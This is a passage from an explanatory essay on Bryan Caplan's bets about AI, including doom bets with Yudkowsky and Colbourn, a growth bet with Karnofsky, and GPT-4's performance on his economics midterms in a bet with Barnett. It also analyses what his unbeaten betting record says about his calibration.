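| Caplan paid | $100 in January 2017 | $250 in April 2026 |
| Caplan gets back in 2030 if he wins | $200 plus inflation | $500 plus inflation |
| Real return if he wins | 5.5% a year | about 21% a year |
| Break-even chance of doom at a 2% real rate | 35% | 46% |

Caplan called this a much better deal than the first, since he doubles his money in under four years. He argued that pessimists should also like it better, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. Colbourn is paying 21% a year after inflation, roughly what a credit card company would charge, so he is less likely to have accepted just to borrow cheaply. His bet is therefore somewhat better evidence of real pessimism than Yudkowsky's, though he could also have accepted for the publicity, since $250 is a small price for it.

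In the same post, Caplan also accused AI pessimists in general of not taking their own view seriously. He thought that if they did, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and he had never met one who claimed to be doing so.

Some evidence supports a milder version of this. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. They found, after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, that people who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be savers. The surveys can't prove that fear caused the lower saving, but Caplan would expect this correlation.

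However, a reason to save less isn't necessarily a reason to borrow massively. Whether borrowing makes sense depends on both the probability of doom and the interest rate. Suppose someone normally wants a 2% annual return for delaying spending, and can borrow for four years at 20% after inflation. Spending $100 now means repaying $207 later, which is worthwhile only if the chance of doom within those four years is above about 48%. At 8% interest, the threshold is about 20%. At either rate, borrowing makes sense for a pessimist who puts the risk at 80% but not for one who puts it at 10%, so Caplan's question is fair to the first.

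Even that person would struggle to find a suitable loan, because banks usually want monthly repayments from the start. Someone who borrows in 2026 and expects the world to end in 2029 will have repaid most of the debt by then. Caplan's bets are unusual in requiring no repayment until the last day.

Caplan also assumes that pessimists want the money for pleasure, but many would rather use it to prevent the disaster. In 2024 Colbourn made a similar but larger bet with someone else, and the €10,000 went directly to a group campaigning for a pause.

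Many people who worry about AI also expect it to make investors rich first. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Yglesias (2026) responded to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had challenged the worriers to make predictions that people could invest on. Yglesias reported that most of the investment advice he had heard from them was bullish, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe AI will become immensely powerful and that this brings a real risk of extinction, and he argued that the first belief matters more for an investor. He admitted it was a little embarrassing that their advice is so hard to tell apart from an optimist's. But their belief in AI's power explains why someone who sees a 10% or 20% chance of extinction would buy shares instead of spending their savings.

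Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same test to whole markets. They argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether it turns out well or badly. If many investors expected to be dead in 20 years, they would see little point in saving, and if they expected to be far richer, they would want to spend some of that wealth early. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher returns to attract money. The economists found that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either such AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong. If they are right, the two ways Caplan could lose out are connected, because fear of doomsday would help push up interest rates.

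There is now a serious argument against that theory. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI speeds up growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca advises caution about inferring investors' expectations of AI from long-term bond yields. If economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates, a low rate is poor evidence that investors have dismissed AI.

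Refusing to bet proves even less than failing to borrow. In a post on Econlib itself, one writer objected to treating people who won't bet as insincere, and compared it to small boys taunting a friend who won't take a dare. The friend may be afraid or just polite.

### The bet with Karnofsky

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically but is undecided on whether the change would be for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He calls their bet "Feast-or-Famine". The bet runs for twenty years from 2024, so they probably made it around the end of that year.

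Caplan gives the exact terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if it is plausible that, in at least one year through 2044, inflation-adjusted world output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and neither man pays in advance.

To quadruple in 20 years, output has to grow by 4^(1/20) − 1, or about 7.2%, a year. At 3% a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. A late boom could still win the bet for Karnofsky, but if growth stayed at 3% until 2040, output would then have to rise by about 26% a year for four years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in human history.

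Karnofsky is risking $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, or about 17%. This figure is easier to interpret than the 35% in the Yudkowsky bet, which includes a loan. It still understates how confident Karnofsky should be, because $5,000 matters less to people who have become much richer. If his income rises in line with world output, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, a bet on the boom alone breaks even at about 31%. If world output instead fell by half, the money could be more valuable to him or impossible to collect.

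Unusually, Caplan judges the result himself. He wrote that he was "humbled by the trust" and would try to deserve it. He has to decide whether either outcome was plausible "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of cases such as AIs that build huge amounts in outer space for their own reasons, which official statistics might ignore because no human buys or sells any of it. Caplan has agreed to count such production. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, neither will owe the other money, but a backup judge will still name a winner. Alex Tabarrok is first on Caplan's list of backup judges.

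William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll handled this problem differently in their 2026 bet on American growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* relies on official government figures, with a neutral arbiter if the result is disputed or the series stops. It counts only humans when calculating output per person, in case statisticians ever add AIs to the population. Using official figures keeps the bettors' opinions out of the result, but an AI economy that the statisticians missed wouldn't count. Their bet also requires a much sharper jump, of 15% in a year. Fifteen years of 10% growth would more than quadruple the world economy and win Karnofsky his $5,000, but none of those years would reach the 15% MacAskill needs.

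## Did GPT-4 win Caplan's exam bet, and what does his betting record show?

GPT-4 hasn't won the bet, because it took only two of Caplan's exams and the bet requires six. But it got an A on both, and by March 2023, about two months after making the bet, Caplan expected to lose. This bet is about whether an AI can do well in an undergraduate economics course, while his bets with Yudkowsky, Colbourn and Karnofsky are about AI ending or transforming the world.

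### A D in January 2023

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason, had assured Caplan that AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested the claim by giving ChatGPT his fall 2022 labour economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. He concluded that Tabarrok was wrong and that AI enthusiasts probably cherry-pick the best output. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this to being unimpressed by a chess-playing horse that wins only three games in ten.

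Matthew Barnett, then studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same D. He said in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that AI had gone in ten years from barely understanding English to getting a D from Caplan. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

In *AI Bet!*, Caplan relied on a base rate. He wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and he doubted that AI was an exception. He gave no source for this figure. A reader replied that anyone who applies this rule will always predict "no", will usually be right, and will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. The rule also doesn't account for how fast a particular technology is improving, which was the whole basis of Barnett's argument.

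Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. The stake is $500 each, and Barnett paid his in January 2023. The wording is a little loose, but if Caplan loses, he presumably has to return that money and pay his own $500, since otherwise Barnett could gain nothing.

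Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair. The judge can't change a grade, only throw out the exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his $500 back. If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan's side keeps the money.

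### GPT-4 takes two exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Barnett soon tried it on the old midterm. He allowed one attempt per question, gave no hints, and marked the answers himself in what he hoped was Caplan's nitpicky style. GPT-4 scored 66 out of 100, and an A started at 60. But Barnett had $500 at stake and had never taught labour economics, so his marks needed checking. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's newsletter, ran the exam again, and Caplan marked the answers. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 earned 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

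One question was about Krugman's example of hot dogs and buns. Students had to say whether Krugman thinks job losses in a sector with rising productivity are a market failure that justifies regulation. GPT-4 answered that he doesn't, and got 10 out of 10.

GPT-4 got only 3 out of 10 on a question about whether licensing car mechanics will definitely raise their wages if it doesn't improve the quality of repairs. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while customers want repairs as much as before. GPT-4 said no, since customers might refuse to pay more for work that is no better. One of Barnett's readers thought "definitely" was too strong, because an easy licence might not keep anyone out of the trade. That objection is fair, but it isn't the reason GPT-4 gave in Caplan's test.

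The two sets of marks also show how much a single attempt depends on luck. On a question about student loans, GPT-4 answered "true" for Barnett and scored 10, but answered "false" for Gray and scored 4. Barnett marked the two long questions much more harshly than Caplan did, giving 17 points out of 40 where Caplan gave 32. Part of the gap is because the answers differed, but both men objected to the same mistake about labour demand in the answers on the minimum wage. Caplan took off three points out of 20 on that question, and Barnett, who had other complaints as well, took off twelve.

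Caplan first thought GPT-4 had earned its A by learning the answers from his blog post about ChatGPT's D. Knowledgeable friends told him that the model had no new training data. To make sure, he gave it the midterm for a new course on economic problems and public policy, which had no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, dated 3 April 2023, Caplan reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. He compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who doubted the resurrection until he touched the wounds.

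GPT-4 got full marks on a question about a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year. The costs exceed the benefits once the population is above 800,000 / 0.01, or 80 million. A reader then tried the question on Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that he believed ran on GPT-4, and got wrong answers in two of its three modes. Gray replied under Caplan's post that he had used no special prompting. He also gave GPT-4 the reader's version of the question, which had different numbers. GPT-4 solved that too, so it wasn't just repeating Caplan's published answer.

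Several readers were more surprised by the exam than by the result. One called the grading "capricious and arbitrary", and others thought the questions were easy but loaded. GPT-4 lost five of 15 points on the question about universal basic income, partly for missing what Caplan called the real point of testing the policy, which was to convince its supporters that it is misguided. One reader accused him of "docking points for disagreeing with your politics". Another defended him, suggesting that the exam mainly tested whether students had understood the assigned reading.

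The complaint is fair, since two of the six questions ask what Caplan thinks. But GPT-4 lost points through this bias, so the bias can't explain why it did well. The bias matters more for judging what the A shows, because a system could do well on such an exam by working out what Caplan wants to hear, and his views are easy to find online. One reader of the original bet doubted that passing exams was economically useful. Another, alluding to Caplan's book about education, joked that school performance has little to do with the skills AIs need on the job.

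### "I'm not conceding the bet"

Caplan admitted after the first test that base rates had "clearly failed me" and called GPT-4 a true exception. But he wrote "I'm not conceding the bet", because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In a Guardian interview from 6 April 2023, *This economist won every bet he made on the future*, he said it was reasonable to forecast that he would lose. The interviewer had wrongly told him that an AI had got As on five of six exams, when GPT-4 had taken only two.

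A single exam roughly reversed Caplan's view of the odds. He had written that he wouldn't have been surprised if AI were getting an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a chance *p* of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it gets at least five As out of six with probability 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. When *p* is 50%, Barnett wins 11% of the time. For Caplan's chance of winning to be as low as 10–15%, *p* has to be around 90%. Barnett was more cautious. After his own test, he wrote that he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win.

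Caplan changed his mind less about AI's effect on the economy. He told The Guardian that the effect would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought, but that he had expected so little that it could be ten times as big as he had predicted "and still not be huge".

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of Caplan conceding or paying, or of anyone running the six-exam test. When he announced his bet with Colbourn in April 2026, he didn't mention Barnett. He is within his rights, as he has until January 2029. He also noted in 2023 that high inflation was eroding the real value of what he would have to repay. Others have conceded more readily. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, from August 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt has admitted defeat in his bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

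Models have since improved so much on GPT-4 that Furman (2026) says he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members with economics PhDs, or on their way to one, if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today. He had made the remark before and stands by it in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*.

### Twenty wins and no losses

If Caplan loses to Barnett, he may lose a perfect record. He has taken that record seriously since at least May 2012, when he wrote *The Bettor's Oath* for Econlib, modelled on the Night's Watch oath in *Game of Thrones*. In it, he promises to bet on his words, refine them or take them back when somebody challenges them, and to state probabilities whenever asked. If he loses a bet, he promises to admit it, pay promptly and never protest that he was "really right". He put the chance that something in the oath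 would prove wrong at 3%, and a reader asked whether he would give odds of 32 to 1.

Caplan's April 2016 inventory listed 22 bets, with nine wins, no losses and 13 still open. He had 14 wins by June 2017. In January 2020 he announced on Econlib that he had won 20 out of 20 and moved the inventory to a public spreadsheet. He told the Guardian in April 2023 that he had won 23 out of 23, though Barnett had credited him with 24 a few weeks earlier. The latest public account of his record seems to be *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a page on the forecasting website Metaculus where anyone can predict the results of his open bets. It describes more than 20 bets and no losses.

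Caplan doesn't think a single bet proves much. In June 2017 he argued on Econlib that a bet is like a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, while a betting record is like a ranking. He wrote that someone who has won 14 out of 14 bets "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". In Econlib's *Why I Win* (2016), he attributed his success to "numeracy and normalcy", meaning that he looks at the numbers and bets against people who say that this time is different.

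Scott Sumner defended Caplan's 20–0 record on Econlib in January 2020. The odds against correctly calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one, and he thought Caplan's bets were, on average, close enough to even odds to make the record extraordinary. Millions of people buy shares, so a few will beat the market for 20 years by luck, but very few public intellectuals have published 20 bets. Sumner would have taken most of the same positions and would have expected to win about 16.

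### Why wins don't measure calibration

The comparison with coin tosses is misleading because even odds aren't the same as an even chance. Two people can agree to stake $100 each on something that is 95% likely, if one of them has misjudged it. The chance of a perfect record depends heavily on how safe the bets were:

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of 20 wins out of 20 | Chance of 23 wins out of 23 |
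|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 8,388,608 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 9% |
| 95% | 36% | 31% |
| 99% | 82% | 79% |

Sumner's estimate of 16 wins out of 20 implies an average chance of 80% per bet. At those odds, the chance of a perfect record is about 1 in 87, which is still impressive but much more likely than one in a million. When a reader raised this point, Sumner agreed that a smart bettor would win all 20 bets much more often than someone tossing coins would.

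The table also treats the bets as independent, but some weren't. In 2009 Caplan bet that American inflation wouldn't reach 10% by January 2016, and in 2013 he bet someone else that it wouldn't exceed 5% by the end of 2015. Inflation stayed low, so he won both. Overlaps like this make a long winning streak more likely than the table implies.

Caplan's betting record doesn't measure his calibration, which is how closely the probabilities he states match what happens. If he is well calibrated, things he calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. For most of the bets he published only odds, not probabilities, and someone who accepts even odds could be 55% or 99% sure of winning. A well-calibrated bettor should also lose some bets. Someone who was 90% sure of each of 20 bets should expect to lose two, and if he won hundreds of such bets without a loss, he would be underconfident.

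In the first bet listed in the inventory, Caplan staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a libertarian congressman, wouldn't be the next president. At those odds he needed to be more than 99.5% sure (200/201) to break even. He won, and that win counts the same in the tally as his far riskier 2008 bet on gasoline. In the gasoline bet, he took even odds that the price would be $3 or less in 2008 dollars ten years later, and Sumner thought Caplan might have lost without the fracking boom.

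A betting record also doesn't show how close each win was. In April 2008, Caplan bet $100 that no EU country with more than 10 million people would officially leave before 1 January 2020. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, some of his readers told him he had lost, but others replied that the terms required an actual departure. Britain left on 31 January 2020, and Caplan won by a month. One reader of his newsletter argued that he deserved to win, since the original quarrel was about whether the EU would collapse and it hadn't. That seems right, but it means the bet was a poor test of that quarrel, because Caplan would have lost if Britain had left five weeks earlier, without being any more wrong about the EU.

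Calibration is fairly easy to test with enough predictions. In January 2021 a reader on Econlib suggested that Caplan publish 50 or 100 predictions for the year with a probability for each, as Scott Alexander does, and count the results. If he were well calibrated and made 100 independent predictions at 80%, he should get about 80 right, and fewer than 70 or more than 90 would be a clear sign of miscalibration. Twenty bets can't provide such a test, because even a perfect record is only about three times as likely for someone with a 95% chance of winning each bet as for someone with a 90% chance.

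### Which bets he takes

The statistician Andrew Gelman was impressed by Caplan's record of 23 wins in 23 bets, and said that even 21 would have been good. But in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* he attributes the record to Caplan's choice of "what pitches to swing at". Gelman says that people come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions, and that Caplan is good at turning these into bets and waits until he is certain or nearly certain to win. Gelman also warns that the public hears about some bets and not others, and that people may bet to make a point or for fun.

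This is a serious problem for the tennis comparison, because a ranked player has to face whoever is in the draw, while Caplan chooses his opponents and negotiates the question and the odds. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he has turned down. Some people also refuse to bet with him. Caplan tried and failed to get the columnist John Podhoretz to bet on Podhoretz's claim that the nuclear deal with Iran effectively guaranteed it nuclear missiles within ten years. If people with weak claims refuse to bet, Caplan misses some easy wins.

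The oath is the best answer to Gelman. If Caplan bets on or retracts anything he says in public, experts who know better can win his money, and he would soon have a bad record. But the oath covers only what he chooses to say, and he can still decide what odds to accept. The stakes are also small. Leaving aside a bet on bank bailouts with an unclear number of takers, the nine wins in the 2016 inventory earned him a total of $354. Another of Gelman's readers thought the small stakes were how Caplan finds opponents, since people will lose $20 or $100 to make a statement.

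Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, has a harsher objection. He asks why Caplan doesn't own a successful hedge fund if he is so far-sighted. Caplan answered on Econlib that he could be right about unemployment and still have no way to profit from shares, because the market might already agree with him. This is a good answer, but it concedes that if the market already knew, Caplan was only better informed than the person who took the bet. That still helps readers decide which pundits to ignore. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against Caplan five months earlier, told sceptics under the June 2017 post to "beware of being too smart to see the bloody obvious", which he said was that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something.

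Independent forecasts could show how hard Caplan's bets are to win. The Metaculus page collects forecasts from the public, and AI systems can now make them too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. If such forecasts give Caplan a 97% chance of winning on the day he makes a bet, then winning it is not impressive.

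Caplan is also about to lose a bet on the climate. In 2014 he bet the economist Yoram Bauman that the average global temperature for 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. According to Bauman's own account, Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), Caplan can still win if the next four years are about 1.24°C cooler than the previous eleven. He risked $333.33 to win $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, and one loss at those odds doesn't show that he is badly calibrated.

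Caplan told the Guardian that "the best predictor of the future is the past", a rule that has served him well in bets on whether something would break or collapse. But in the climate bet and the exam bet, the past was a rising trend, and he bet that it would level off. Temperatures had been rising for decades by 2014, and by 2023 AI had gone in ten years from hardly understanding a sentence to earning a D.
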